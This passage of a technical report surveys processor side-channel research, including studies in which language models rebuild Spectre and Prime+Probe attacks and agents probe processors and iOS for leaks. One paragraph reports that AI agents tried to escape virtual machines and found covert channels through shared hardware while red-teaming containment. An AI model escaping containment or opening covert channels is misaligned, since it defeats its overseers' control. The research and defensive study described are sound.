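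Noise can cause false alarms, because an interrupt between two runs may change the cache as much as a leak would. Oleksenko and colleagues wrote a kernel module that takes up to 4,500 measurements per second, and they used statistical tests to separate leaks from noise. They had two false alarms in 88 machine-days of testing. Missed leaks are harder to count. Trujillo and Yan's attack on AMD's Spectre defence needed a timer to expire between two particular instructions, which is unlikely to happen in a short random program.

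### TREVEX

*TREVEX*, which researchers at the German security institute CISPA published in 2026, relies on the fact that an operation such as a division has only one correct result, so it needs neither a contract nor an emulator. According to SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), *TREVEX* runs an attacker's program and a victim's program on two threads of the same core. Both execute the same or similar instructions, so any internal buffer they use is likely to contain some of the victim's data. If traces in the cache show that the attacker's operation briefly produced more than one value, the processor has passed on data it should not have.

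SecWest reports that a search took 25 hours per chip. The search ran 100 test programs for each of 14,000 instructions and repeated each program 100 times, for a total of 140 million executions. At that rate, testing one chip of each of the study's 20 microarchitectures, from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin, takes about 21 days of machine time.

*TREVEX* rediscovered the original Meltdown flaw, the data sampling attacks and Downfall, which no earlier program of this kind had detected. The only entirely new leak it found was in AMD's floating-point divider. The project also counts as new some findings that extend known flaws. It found a flaw that briefly passes wrong floating-point results to later instructions on Zhaoxin's processors and, with a new trigger, on AMD's. It also found a known type of leak on microarchitectures that nobody had listed as vulnerable.

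### Language models that rebuild known attacks

Adapting an attack to another processor usually takes an expert. In *uGen* (May 2026), Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues tested whether language models could write working demonstrations of Spectre v1 and Prime+Probe for a given machine.

The tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder, all released between May 2024 and July 2025 and far behind the best models of late 2026. When the models were given no expert knowledge, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre demonstration in two of ten attempts, and the other two never did. No model produced a working Prime+Probe attack. The models' attempts included most of the components of each attack but left some out or put them in the wrong place. When nothing leaked, an agent that judged its own work also tended to blame the processor's defences or noise and then stop.

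Dipta and colleagues therefore gave the models written guidance on the parts they got wrong, tools for measuring the hardware, and a separate agent to check the results. The table shows the results of ten attempts by each model at each attack on an AMD processor, with the average cost and time per attempt.

| Model | Spectre v1 | Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 10, $3.01, 5.9 minutes | 7 of 10, $1.57, 3.7 minutes |
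| GPT-4o | 6 of 10, $2.30, 4.7 minutes | 7 of 10, $1.15, 4.2 minutes |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 of 10, $1.25, 5.8 minutes | 8 of 10, $1.22, 7.1 minutes |

The results were similar on Intel and Arm processors, but the standard for success was modest. A Spectre demonstration had to recover at least half of a planted secret, and a Prime+Probe demonstration only had to show a timing difference of five cycles, which is much less than recovering a key.

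The costs also exclude preparation. People wrote the task descriptions and supplied working versions of both attacks, which the system used to find the models' mistakes. Agents wrote the guidance documents, but an expert had to correct five of the eight that GPT-4o needed for Spectre and one of Qwen3-Coder's six. Claude Sonnet 4's documents needed no corrections.

### Measuring an unfamiliar processor

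In 2018, the RISC-V Foundation, which oversees an open instruction set used by many chip makers, said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre or Meltdown. Researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on commercial RISC-V processors, the XuanTie C910 and the SiFive P550. They also found that how well a defence works depends on the chip, so each design needs its own tests.

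ProcReverser, which Lyu and colleagues described in November 2026, uses agents to carry out such tests. The researchers wrote 26 questions about a processor's behaviour, such as how many return addresses its predictor can store, or whether its branch predictor keeps what it has learned when another process starts. Five agents, all running the model GLM-5.3-Flash, share the work of designing an experiment, reviewing it, writing the test program, diagnosing failures and interpreting the measurements. A check written as ordinary code rejects any conclusion until the measurements have ruled out the alternatives that the agents listed in advance.

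On the 16 C910 questions for which independent answers were available, 65 of 80 attempts (81%) were correct. On a simulated processor whose settings the agents could not see, 83 of 100 attempts were correct. Without the check, a single agent was right about 18% of the time on either processor, and five agents were right 69% of the time on the C910 and 72% on the simulated processor.

The check helped when the agents had to find out whether a prefetcher was active on the simulated processor. Reading memory in order took 6.91 cycles per cache line, while reading it in shuffled order took 15.78. Without the check, the agents repeated this comparison and wrongly concluded that the prefetcher was on, although other mechanisms can also make ordered reads faster. With the check, they had to add a measurement they had planned but left out, of whether the cache already held a line that the program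 had never requested. It almost never did, and they correctly reported that they had detected no prefetching.

Each attempt used about 12.9 million tokens and 23 runs of a test program on average. The agents needed little help beyond the questions and access to the chips, but they repeated some errors. On the C910, all five attempts to measure how far the processor runs ahead after a wrong prediction gave the wrong answer, and an attacker would need to know that distance. On the P550, the agents answered 23 of the 26 questions, but Lyu and colleagues had no reference answers to check them against. The agents concluded that none of the software methods they tried would reset the branch predictor, which matters for any defence that relies on clearing it. ProcReverser has not been shown to work on Intel, AMD or Arm processors, and its answers describe the conditions for an attack without demonstrating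 one.

### New channels in iOS

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (May 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for unknown channels in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Any app can request certain information from iOS, such as system-wide statistics, and small changes in it may reveal what the user is doing in another app. The model read the system's documentation and proposed possible channels. A second stage rejected proposals that contradicted the documentation or that an ordinary app could not use. A short experiment then kept only those that identified the user's activity at least twice as well as guessing.

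This process produced 39 previously unreported channels. Using the best combination of new and known channels, the researchers could identify the app a user had opened, out of 100, with 98.1% accuracy, and the website, out of 100, with 96.7%. Without the known channels, accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites, so Apple could not solve the problem by blocking only those channels. On the much newer iOS 26.4.2, accuracy was 96.5% for websites and 82.0% for apps, though the app figure comes from only one test recording per app.

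In the main experiments, the researchers needed only 50 recordings of each activity. They decided what the attacking app was allowed to do, gave the model the channels known from earlier studies, and manually collected the app recordings on the newest version. They reported the channels to Apple in January 2026.

Xu and colleagues point out that processor leaks would require different measurements and checks. The model would also lack the kind of public documentation it started from in their study.

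Outside these studies, companies have watched stronger models try to get past isolation. In August 2026, an agent trying to escape from a virtual machine judged hardware flaws too unreliable and used software bugs instead, according to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that red-team agents testing the company's containment had found communication channels through shared hardware. The two results are compatible because the programs at both ends of a covert channel cooperate, whereas the victim of an attack does not.

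### Who gains from cheaper search

A manufacturer has the complete design of its processor, so it can search for leaks before the chip is made by simulating the processor and following a secret through every buffer. *Phantom Trails* (de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues) applied this method to an open RISC-V processor design. In 24 hours, their program found all of the design's known speculative execution flaws and a new variant. An outsider who tests a finished chip sees only the traces that reach the cache or affect timing, and may miss leaks that simulation would show. However, simulation is much slower than running a real chip, and commercial processors are more complicated than this open design.

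A flaw found before any chips are made can be fixed by changing only the design. If the manufacturer finds the flaw in the first finished chips, it may still be able to correct the silicon or prepare a microcode update before customers receive the chips. Attackers who later run the same search program would find only flaws that the manufacturer had already seen. This advantage depends on manufacturers running such programs and fixing what they find.

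For chips already sold, quick automated search helps attackers more than manufacturers. Attackers can buy the same processor and test it for 25 hours, without the design or the manufacturer's permission. AMD's divider leak stayed unreported for about nine years. A manufacturer that finds such a flaw first must still get a fix onto every machine. Server firmware has the same problem. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found with an AI model and helped to patch. The fix could take months to reach machines in use, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

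Administrators can use agents that rebuild known attacks to check whether a defence works on their own machines, without waiting for an expert to adapt a published attack. Attackers can use the same agents to adapt those attacks to unpatched machines. Skilled attackers gain less because they could already do this, so the main change is probably that less skilled attackers can try.

An attacker must also use a leak to steal data, and the agents in these studies never stole real data through a new processor leak. At present, easier search probably favours manufacturers while a processor is being designed and attackers once it is in use. Stronger models could shift the balance either way, but a search that finds nothing would still give less assurance than a proof that the design does not leak.

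## How much leaks and what it is worth to an attacker

A newly found processor leak may be useless to an attacker or may expose a company's cryptographic keys. Its value depends on how fast it leaks information, how short the secret is, and how hard it is to run a program on the victim's machine and find the secret there. Information theory sets exact limits on the speed. Evidence on the other factors comes from experiments, most of which researchers ran on their own lab machines with little else running.

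### The capacity of a noisy yes-or-no signal

Suppose each of an attacker's measurements gives a 0 or a 1 and is wrong with probability e, whichever value is correct. The channel's capacity, the most information that a reading can carry on average, is

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

A reading that is always right carries one bit. A reading that is wrong half the time carries nothing, because a coin toss would do as well. For an attacker who takes 1,000 readings per second, the formula gives:

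| Wrong readings | Information per second | Time to carry a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 bits | 0.26 seconds |
| 10% | 531 bits | 0.5 seconds |
| 40% | 29 bits | 9 seconds |
| 49% | 0.29 bits | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 0 bits | Never |

When the error rate is close to 50%, the channel's capacity falls with the square of the gap between the two. Going from 40% errors to 49% makes the gap ten times smaller and the attack 100 times longer. The number of power traces an attacker needs against a smartcard follows the same square law.

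Two cooperating programs can approach the capacity by using error-control coding, which spreads their message over many readings. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that reliable signalling through a noisy covert channel requires such coding. The victim of a side channel does not cooperate, so the attacker usually measures the same bit many times and takes the majority. With 40% errors, the majority of 101 readings is wrong only about 2% of the time. This yields about ten bits per second instead of 29, still enough to steal a key in half a minute.

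Noise therefore stops an attack only if the secret changes, or the victim stops using it, before the attacker has enough readings. Noise can also slow honest users. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database in which every user with a copy of an item must approve each update. A spy with access to secret data can signal a 1 to an outside accomplice by rejecting the accomplice's update and a 0 by approving it. The system can add noise to this signal by making users reject updates at random. With 13 other users who each reject 10% of updates, the spy's channel falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update takes almost five attempts on average.

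Some kinds of noise slow a system only slightly. The covert-channel guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government manuals on computer security, describes a system that blurred every program's clock and ran 5% to 6% slower. Adding decoy processes can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but an attacker can still get the same amount of data by waiting four times as long.

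### Seconds for a key, millennia for a disk

Attacks leak data at very different speeds. The table shows how long some of them would take at their published rates, excluding preparation time. The Cloudflare figure comes from the 2026 Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers.

| Attack | Rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide+Power | 4.82 bits per hour | 2 days | 190 million years |
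| Spectre on Cloudflare Workers | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| Interrupt injection | 44 bits per second | 6 seconds | 5,800 years |
| VMSCAPE | 256 bits per second | 1 second | 990 years |
| Meltdown | 4 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | 23 days |

Only Meltdown could copy a disk in a reasonable time, but all five could steal a key that stays in use for a week. An attacker with the key to an encrypted backup can decrypt a stolen copy of the backup instead of leaking the terabyte of data.

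An attacker can often recover a key even if a few of the leaked bits are wrong. The Workers attack read 99.16% of bits correctly, which leaves about two wrong bits in a 256-bit key. If the attacker can check candidate keys, for example against the matching public key, they can try every correction of up to four bits. This takes about 178 million attempts and succeeds more than nine times in ten.

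Finding the secret often takes longer than reading it. At the speed of interrupt injection, reading a 100-character line of a password file takes about 18 seconds, but the attack first needed almost half an hour to locate the kernel and the file.

### The Orange Book's limits

Military computers raised this question early, because a program that handles classified files must not be able to signal to one that does not. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds:

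- A channel above 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the guideline considers it inappropriate to call a system secure if it leaks as fast as a common device displays its output.
- A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because removing it could cost too much performance.
- If a channel may exceed one bit in ten seconds, the system should, wherever possible, be able to record its use, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

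Limits on the leak rate protect bulk data better than short secrets such as keys. At 1 bit per second, an uncompressed 512-by-512-pixel image at eight bits per pixel takes 24 days to leak. A 256-bit key takes just over four minutes at that rate, and 43 minutes at one bit every ten seconds.

The guide in *The Rainbow Books* criticises the thresholds for this reason. It gives the example of a system that processes 10,000 classified satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, 100 times the "high" threshold. The guide considers this threat negligible because a spy could extract at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and would have to keep going long enough for auditors to notice. In its other example, a system creates 64-bit keys that each last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks such a key in under 11 minutes, so the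 guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key expires before it has fully leaked. By the same reasoning, a 256-bit key that a web server uses for a year would need a limit of about 0.7 bits per day.

Even a correctly calculated capacity can mislead, because it is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two for the next, then four, then eight. Its capacity is zero, since each bit takes twice as long as the one before, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. They propose that designers also state the length of message they will tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what accuracy.

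### What no analysis can recover

The data-processing inequality limits what even a perfect analyst can learn. Call the secret X, the attacker's observations Y, and whatever the attacker computes from those observations Z. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. The inequality holds for any computation, however clever or long, so analysis can reveal what the observations contain but cannot add to it.

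In the cache attack on AES, the first table lookup leaves 16 candidates for a key byte, and no attacker, however skilled, can tell which is correct without further observations. An attacker who records only 100 yes-or-no readings has at most a 1 in 2¹⁵⁶ chance of guessing a random 256-bit key from them.

This protection is weaker for secrets that are partly predictable. The cache attack on a language model's replies revealed at most six bits about each token, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. An attacker can guess much of the rest because ordinary language is predictable, but can't do the same for a random key.

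The inequality also ignores how hard a computation is. An RSA public key contains all the information needed to work out the private key, and only the difficulty of factoring keeps that key secret. A leak can remove that difficulty. In the attack on Apple's prefetcher, just over half the bits of one prime were enough to calculate the rest, and a better method might need fewer.

Most importantly, the limit applies to a given set of observations, and a capable attacker can go and get better ones:

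- More sensitive measurements, such as the amplified cache signal in the attack on Cloudflare Workers.
- Chosen inputs, such as the ciphertexts in Hertzbleed, which magnified the effect of a single key bit.
- Patience, because each new measurement adds information as long as the victim keeps using the same secret.
- Combined channels, because two leaks that are harmless separately may not be harmless together.

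A defender who wants to rely on the inequality therefore needs an upper bound on everything the hardware reveals over the secret's lifetime, which the rate of the best published attack does not provide.

### Attacks in working clouds

Laboratory experiments usually start with the attacker and the victim on the same quiet machine. In a public cloud, the attacker must first land on the victim's server, then find the right part of the cache or memory while other customers use it. Amazon's security paper for EC2 ruled out Prime+Probe attacks on the last-level cache as impractical. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim on Google Cloud Run.

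At first the results supported Amazon. In the cloud, other programs accessed each cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet laboratory machine. The best existing method of building an eviction set succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory but only 56% in the cloud, and working between three and five in the morning hardly helped. Covering all 57,344 cache sets of a typical server would have taken 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run stops a program after an hour at most.

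Zhao and colleagues solved this by shortening each test so that other programs had less time to disturb it. They discarded 15 of every 16 candidate addresses in advance, because addresses in different sets of the mid-level cache cannot share a set in the last-level cache. They then used binary search to find the remaining addresses they needed. The preparation now took 2.4 minutes.

They still had to find the set the victim was using. The victim's signing loop accessed the set at regular intervals, about 410,000 times per second, while other customers' accesses had no such rhythm. A program that looked for this frequency found the right set in 94% of attempts, after six seconds on average.

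The complete attack took 19 seconds on average and produced a signal from 47 of 52 victims. It recovered a median of 81% of the bits of each ECDSA nonce, with 3% of those bits wrong. As in Minerva, partial nonces can be enough to compute the private key. But the victim ran an outdated version of OpenSSL that branched on secret bits. The researchers also knew which library it used, could make it sign on request, and had already placed their program on its machine using a method from earlier work.

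The attack on Cloudflare Workers needed no outdated software, but it too worked best in good conditions. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments at night, with the attacker and victim fixed to one machine whose processor was only 10% to 25% busy. The attack succeeded less often as the load rose. However, Cloudflare ran one process per machine, and a program could get into the same process as another in about a second. Cloudflare also uses very similar processors throughout its network, so an attack tuned on one server would probably work on others.

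In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues (2026) went further and stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine in Google's cloud. They combined the 2018 Foreshadow flaw with a simple speculative read past the end of an array. According to *Rain*, the attack took 15 hours on average in noisy conditions and required no detailed knowledge of the host or the victim's machine. According to a WHY2025 (2025) conference listing, the attackers never interacted with the victim. CyberScoop reports that the team worked on dedicated hosts to avoid harming other customers, so the 15 hours probably do not include the time needed to find a stranger's machine. On Amazon's cloud, the attack reached only the host's non-sensitive data.

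These studies show that such attacks can work in commercial clouds, but not that criminals use them. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* (2026) reports that Cloudflare found no sign of active exploitation over the previous three years. Most attackers can get in more easily with a stolen password or through an unpatched program.

### How vulnerability scores treat leaks

Companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, to decide what to fix first. In version 3.1, the base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how badly it affects the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. The score does not account for how fast data leaks. Meltdown and the first variant of Spectre both received 5.6, a medium score, although Meltdown leaks data far faster and does not depend on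 finding suitable code in the victim.

A leak of this kind gets a lower severity score because the attacker must already run code on the machine, the attack is difficult, and it only reads data. The first deduction makes sense for a company's own server, where strangers should not be running code, but less sense for a cloud provider, whose business, as the *Rain* researchers told CyberScoop, is to "provide remote code execution as a service". The scoring standard lets each organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, but an administrator who sorts a list by the published base score will not see that adjustment.

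Scores also rate each flaw separately, so they can miss the danger of a combination. Cloud providers' defences kept each of the two flaws that *Rain* combined from being dangerous on its own. Google judged the combination by what it could do to customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud security programme had ever given.

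## Is the supply of such gaps finite?

The table compares the eight families of attack. In the fourth column, "removed" means that the hardware no longer leaks or faults. "Out of reach" means that the attacker can no longer observe or trigger the effect, and "small" means that any remaining leak or fault is too slow or too rare to matter.

| Family | Root cause | Attacker position | What closed it | Cost | What reopened it |
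|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of cryptographic code | The work done depends on the key | Sends requests or runs code on the machine | Constant-time code (out of reach) | Slower code, checks for each compiler and chip | Compilers, prefetchers, clock speed |
| Shared caches | Programs compete for the same space | Runs code on the machine | Randomised or divided caches (out of reach) | 4% to 13% slower if randomised, less cache each if divided | Faster searches and occupancy attacks on randomised caches |
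| Meltdown and successors | The processor passes on data before it acts on a check | Runs code on the machine | New silicon (removed), cleared buffers (out of reach) | Over 30% in kernel tests on old chips, under 3% on newer ones | The same leak in other buffers |
| Spectre | The processor runs ahead on wrong predictions | Runs code on the machine | Isolated or flushed predictors, separate processes (out of reach) | Extra work at each switch between programs | Kernels that train themselves, interrupts, stale predictions |
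| Rowhammer | Opening a memory row disturbs its neighbours | Runs code on the machine | Early refreshes (small) | About 8% slower with exact counting | Access patterns that evade the tracker |
| Smartcards | Power use depends on data, and faults corrupt results | Holds the device | Masking and sensors (small) | d² multiplications for d shares | A mask of only 32 bits |
| Power and voltage through software | Software can read energy use or change the voltage | Runs code or controls the host | Restricted readings, disabled voltage register (out of reach) | No undervolting, coarser readings | Clock speed, management controllers |
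| Confidential virtual machines | The host controls start-up, scheduling and the memory wires | Controls the host or holds the machine | Encryption and page ownership (out of reach) | About 27% extra memory for full freshness, which vendors do not offer | Start-up attacks, interposers |

Vendors have removed the cause in only one case, the original Meltdown flaw. The fix does not slow correct programs, because they never use the result of a forbidden read and the processor can return zero instead. Most of the other causes are by-products of things customers want. Caches and predictors make programs fast, dense memory is cheap, and a variable clock saves power.

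The families also differ in whether separating the parties would help. Attacks through caches, branch predictors and memory rows work between programs that share them, and end if the programs stop sharing. Separation doesn't protect a web server that replies more slowly for some keys, or a stolen smartcard, because the attacker measures the secret computation itself.

Defences have also failed for different reasons. Attackers beat randomised caches and TRR by finding better ways to attack components already known to be vulnerable. The early Meltdown fixes failed because nobody had considered certain components. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* that Intel's fix for Foreshadow flushed the innermost data cache but not the buffers beside it, which the next attacks used. A complete list of components would have prevented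 that mistake, but the designers of randomised caches needed an argument that covered every possible search method.

### Why optimisations leak

The case for an endless supply of gaps is that the shortcuts engineers use to speed up processors can leak information. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one cycle. If a tenth of all divisions use this shortcut, the average falls to 28.9 cycles, about 10% fewer. But anyone who can time a division learns whether its divisor was one of those two values, an average of 0.47 bits of information per division. Always taking 32 cycles would prevent this leak but lose the speedup.

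The same holds for any task. If its slowest input takes M cycles and its average is below M, the time must depend on the input. The variation that saves time also leaks information about the input. Improvements that speed up every input equally, such as faster transistors, do not leak in this way, but they have become harder to get. In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues (2021) expected designers to turn to increasingly exotic shortcuts as a result.

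This argument is incomplete, because time can depend on the input without depending on anything secret. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a processor that stores the results of earlier calculations and reuses them. Looking up a result by the values being calculated on reveals those values through timing, while looking it up by register names reveals only which instruction ran, which constant-time code already treats as public. Lookup by value is the fastest, but other versions still give a substantial speedup.

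### A prediction from the research literature

*Opening Pandora's Box* reviewed published ideas for faster processors, assuming that manufacturers would eventually adopt some of them. It identified seven kinds of optimisation that would expose data previously thought safe. For example, a processor might skip a multiplication by zero, guess a value before it arrives from memory, or skip a write if the memory already holds the same value (a silent store). If one processor had all seven, no input or result of any instruction would be safe, and current constant-time programming would stop working.

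The researchers demonstrated an attack on silent stores using a simulated processor and a constant-time version of AES. The program leaves eight 16-bit intermediate values in memory after encrypting a victim's message. The attacker then gets the same program to encrypt a message under the attacker's own key, which overwrites those values. If a new value equals the old one, the processor skips the write, which changes how long the encryption takes. Trying all 65,536 possibilities for each of the eight values takes at most 524,288 encryptions and yields the key. The timing difference exceeded 100 cycles, but only because the researchers had added code to the victim's program to magnify it.

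At the time, they believed that few of the seven were in commercial processors, though there was evidence of a limited form of silent stores in Intel's. The following year, researchers found one of the seven, prefetchers that treat data as addresses, in Apple's chips, which led to the GoFetch attack.

Value prediction came next. In 2025, *FLOP*, by Kim, Chuang and colleagues, showed that Apple's M3, M4 and A17 Pro processors guess what a read from memory will return. If the same instruction has returned the same value about 250 times, the processor assumes that it will do so again and computes with that value for up to 330 cycles before the real one arrives. The researchers detected this by timing reads of up to 500 memory locations in random order. The M3 took about half as long when all the locations held the same value as when they held random ones, while the M2 took equally long in both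 cases.

The predictor does not guess eight-byte values other than zero, perhaps because memory addresses are eight bytes long and guessing a wrong one would be dangerous. *FLOP* got around this by making the processor guess a small number that a program used to choose between addresses. A malicious web page could then read Google Maps location history and Proton Mail messages in Safari, and credit card details from online shops in Chrome.

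In *SLAP*, also published in 2025, Kim, Genkin and Yarom found a related predictor that guesses the address of the next read in Apple's M2 to M4 chips and the A15 to A17 chips in iPhones. After 500 or more reads at evenly spaced addresses, the processor loads from the next address in the sequence even if the program asks for a different one. An attack using this predictor recovered Gmail, Amazon and Reddit content in Safari. The researchers told Apple in May 2024, and Apple had given them no schedule for a fix when they published.

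*Opening Pandora's Box* did not list address prediction among its seven optimizations, so even a careful survey of published ideas missed one that was about to ship. Advance warning still helps programmers. *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures* (2024) checked existing cryptographic code against the predicted leaks and found, for example, that silent stores would expose secrets in libsodium. It also describes how to rewrite programs to protect them against two of the seven.

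### Defences that open new channels

A defence can leak information as well. Per-row activation counting (PRAC), the most reliable known defence against Rowhammer, pauses memory traffic when a row reaches its activation limit. Woo and Saileshwar (2025), in *When Mitigations Backfire*, showed that other programs can use these pauses to learn what a victim is doing. Each protective refresh blocks a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, so a read that coincides with one takes noticeably longer.

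The attack is precise because PRAC counts exactly. An attacker and a victim can have data in the same memory row, since a row is often larger than a page. Suppose PRAC triggers a pause once a row has been opened 500 times. If the pause comes right after the attacker opens the row once, the victim must have opened it 499 times. In simulation, this method revealed bits of a key in the table-based version of AES after fewer than 200 encryptions. Two cooperating programs could send each other up to 124,000 bits per second.

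Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*, independently found the same problem. In their simulations, a channel through PRAC carried 38,600 bits per second and one through refresh management (RFM) carried 48,600. They could also tell which website a browser was loading.

Both groups proposed refreshing threatened rows on a fixed schedule that does not depend on what programs do, so the pauses reveal nothing about them. At a Rowhammer threshold of 1,024 activations, this slowed programs by 3.4% in one study and 7.0% in the other. The slowdown grows steeply at lower thresholds. For a threshold of 64, Bostancı and colleagues proposed starting each counter at a random value instead. Programs then ran 9.2 times as fast as under the fixed schedule, but 14% of the channel's capacity remained.

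PRAC's leak is therefore weak evidence that the supply of such gaps is endless. It shows that a new defence needs the same scrutiny as any other new component, but the fixed schedule closes the channel without opening another of the same kind. Such a schedule should also add less overhead on today's DDR5 modules, where bits flip at 5,000 activations or more, than it did in either study.

### A finite list of components

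The supply of gaps may be finite because any given processor has a finite number of components that programs share. If time protection could divide or reset all of them, no timing channel between programs would remain.

BOOM, an open-source processor that executes instructions out of order, holds more than 500,000 bits of internal state, according to *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023). It can therefore be in more than 2^500,000 states, which is too many to test individually, but a proof can cover them all at once.

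There may also be fewer causes than the number of named attacks suggests. Intel processors carry out complex instructions by running small built-in programs of microcode, which contain branches. Mosier, Nemati and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode*, found that the processor always predicts that a conditional branch in microcode will not jump. When the guess is wrong, later instructions briefly run with data that the microcode was about to withhold. On some Intel chips, these wrong guesses cause several attacks that researchers had classified as variants of Spectre or Meltdown, including the leak through out-of-bounds exceptions.

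A single microcode change could block most of the leaks that Mosier and colleagues discuss, though Intel had released no update when they published. Their work also supports the view that the supply is not finite, because it exposed a layer of the processor that earlier classifications had ignored. A new leak in that layer revealed the contents of an internal buffer that no software is allowed to read.

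### Proving that a chip leaks no more than it should

To prove that a processor does not leak, its designers first need a precise definition of a leak. They can use a contract that lists what a program's execution may reveal, as programs that search for leaks do. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for writing such contracts for processors that execute speculatively.

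Let C(p, s) be everything that the contract lets an attacker learn when program p runs with secret s, and let H(p, s) be everything that an attacker can observe on the real processor, cycle by cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets s and s′,

C(p, s) = C(p, s′) implies H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

Under a contract that reveals only the number being divided, dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 should look the same. The processor with the fast division takes one cycle for the first and 32 for the second, so it violates this contract. It does satisfy a contract that reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

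A contract divides the work between chip designers and programmers. The designers prove that the chip satisfies the contract. The programmers prove that nothing the contract allows the chip to leak about their program depends on a secret, and they can do this without knowing how the chip works inside. Together, these proofs guarantee that the program does not leak secrets on that chip to the kind of attacker they assume.

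Researchers have completed such proofs for several small processors. Reineke lists DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex, which execute instructions in order. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes automatically generating suitable contracts for the same three designs. Ibex is good enough for commercial products, but the analysis covered its two-stage version with one group of instructions switched off.

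Tan and colleagues extended the method to simple out-of-order processors. The obvious way to check a contract is to simulate four machines. Two simple ones show whether the contract allows runs with different secrets to differ, and two copies of the real design show whether they do. Tan and colleagues removed the simple machines because a correct processor finishes its instructions in program order, so its record of finished instructions already contains what those machines would show. Their method verified every secure design in the study, whereas the four-machine method verified none within seven days.

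Other researchers have verified software and hardware together. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) used a system called Knox to do this for hardware security modules, which are small dedicated devices that hold keys and perform a few operations with them. The proof shows that the device's outputs, including their exact timing, reveal no more than its specification allows.

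Suppose a device is specified to accept a PIN and answer "right" or "wrong". Someone who knows only those answers must then be able to predict its behaviour in every clock cycle. A device that compared the PIN digit by digit and stopped at the first mismatch, as TENEX did with passwords, would fail because its timing would reveal more than the answer. Athalye and colleagues completed proofs for three devices, ruling out timing leaks as well as hardware and software bugs. Knox links the circuit to the specification in a single step, which works only for small programs. Its successor, Parfait, breaks the proof into stages to handle larger ones.

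### Power, voltage and imperfect chips

These proofs cover digital circuits, in which every signal is a 0 or a 1 and changes only on a clock tick. Tan and colleagues exclude power side channels, as did Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who warned that attacks based on energy use can get past defences that divide components between programs. Hertzbleed confirmed this a year later. Even on a perfectly divided processor, programs would still share one power limit.

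Proofs can also address power leakage. Reineke describes a contract for the Ibex processor that covers power use, though the researchers had to work out by hand how the processor's internal state corresponds to the contract's. Within the model, masked software that meets such a contract should not leak through power. Measurements are still needed to check that the model matches the physical chip.

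All the proofs rely on a more basic assumption, that each calculation finishes before the next clock tick, and voltage attacks such as Plundervolt break it. Designers can prevent these attacks by not letting software set unsafe voltages, but a proof about the circuit will not show whether they have succeeded.

A manufacturer cannot test a memory chip once, find its weakest row and rely on the result, because Rowhammer thresholds vary between measurements. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds of 317,985 rows 1,000 times each, across 212 DDR4 chips from the three major manufacturers. The lowest threshold changed between measurements by at least 21%, and the weakest row in a bank in one measurement could be only the 213th weakest in another.

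Olgun and colleagues calculated that if a defence relied on a single measurement of the weakest row, the worst module with simple error correction would have an uncorrectable error about once every 14,200 hours, or 1.6 years. Checking all the memory for errors about every 65 hours, and giving extra protection to any row that had flipped, would extend this to about 2,100 years. That may be enough for one computer, but 100,000 such modules under constant attack would still have about 48 errors a year, so closing the gap in memory can only mean making errors rare enough.

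### Whether proofs reach fast processors

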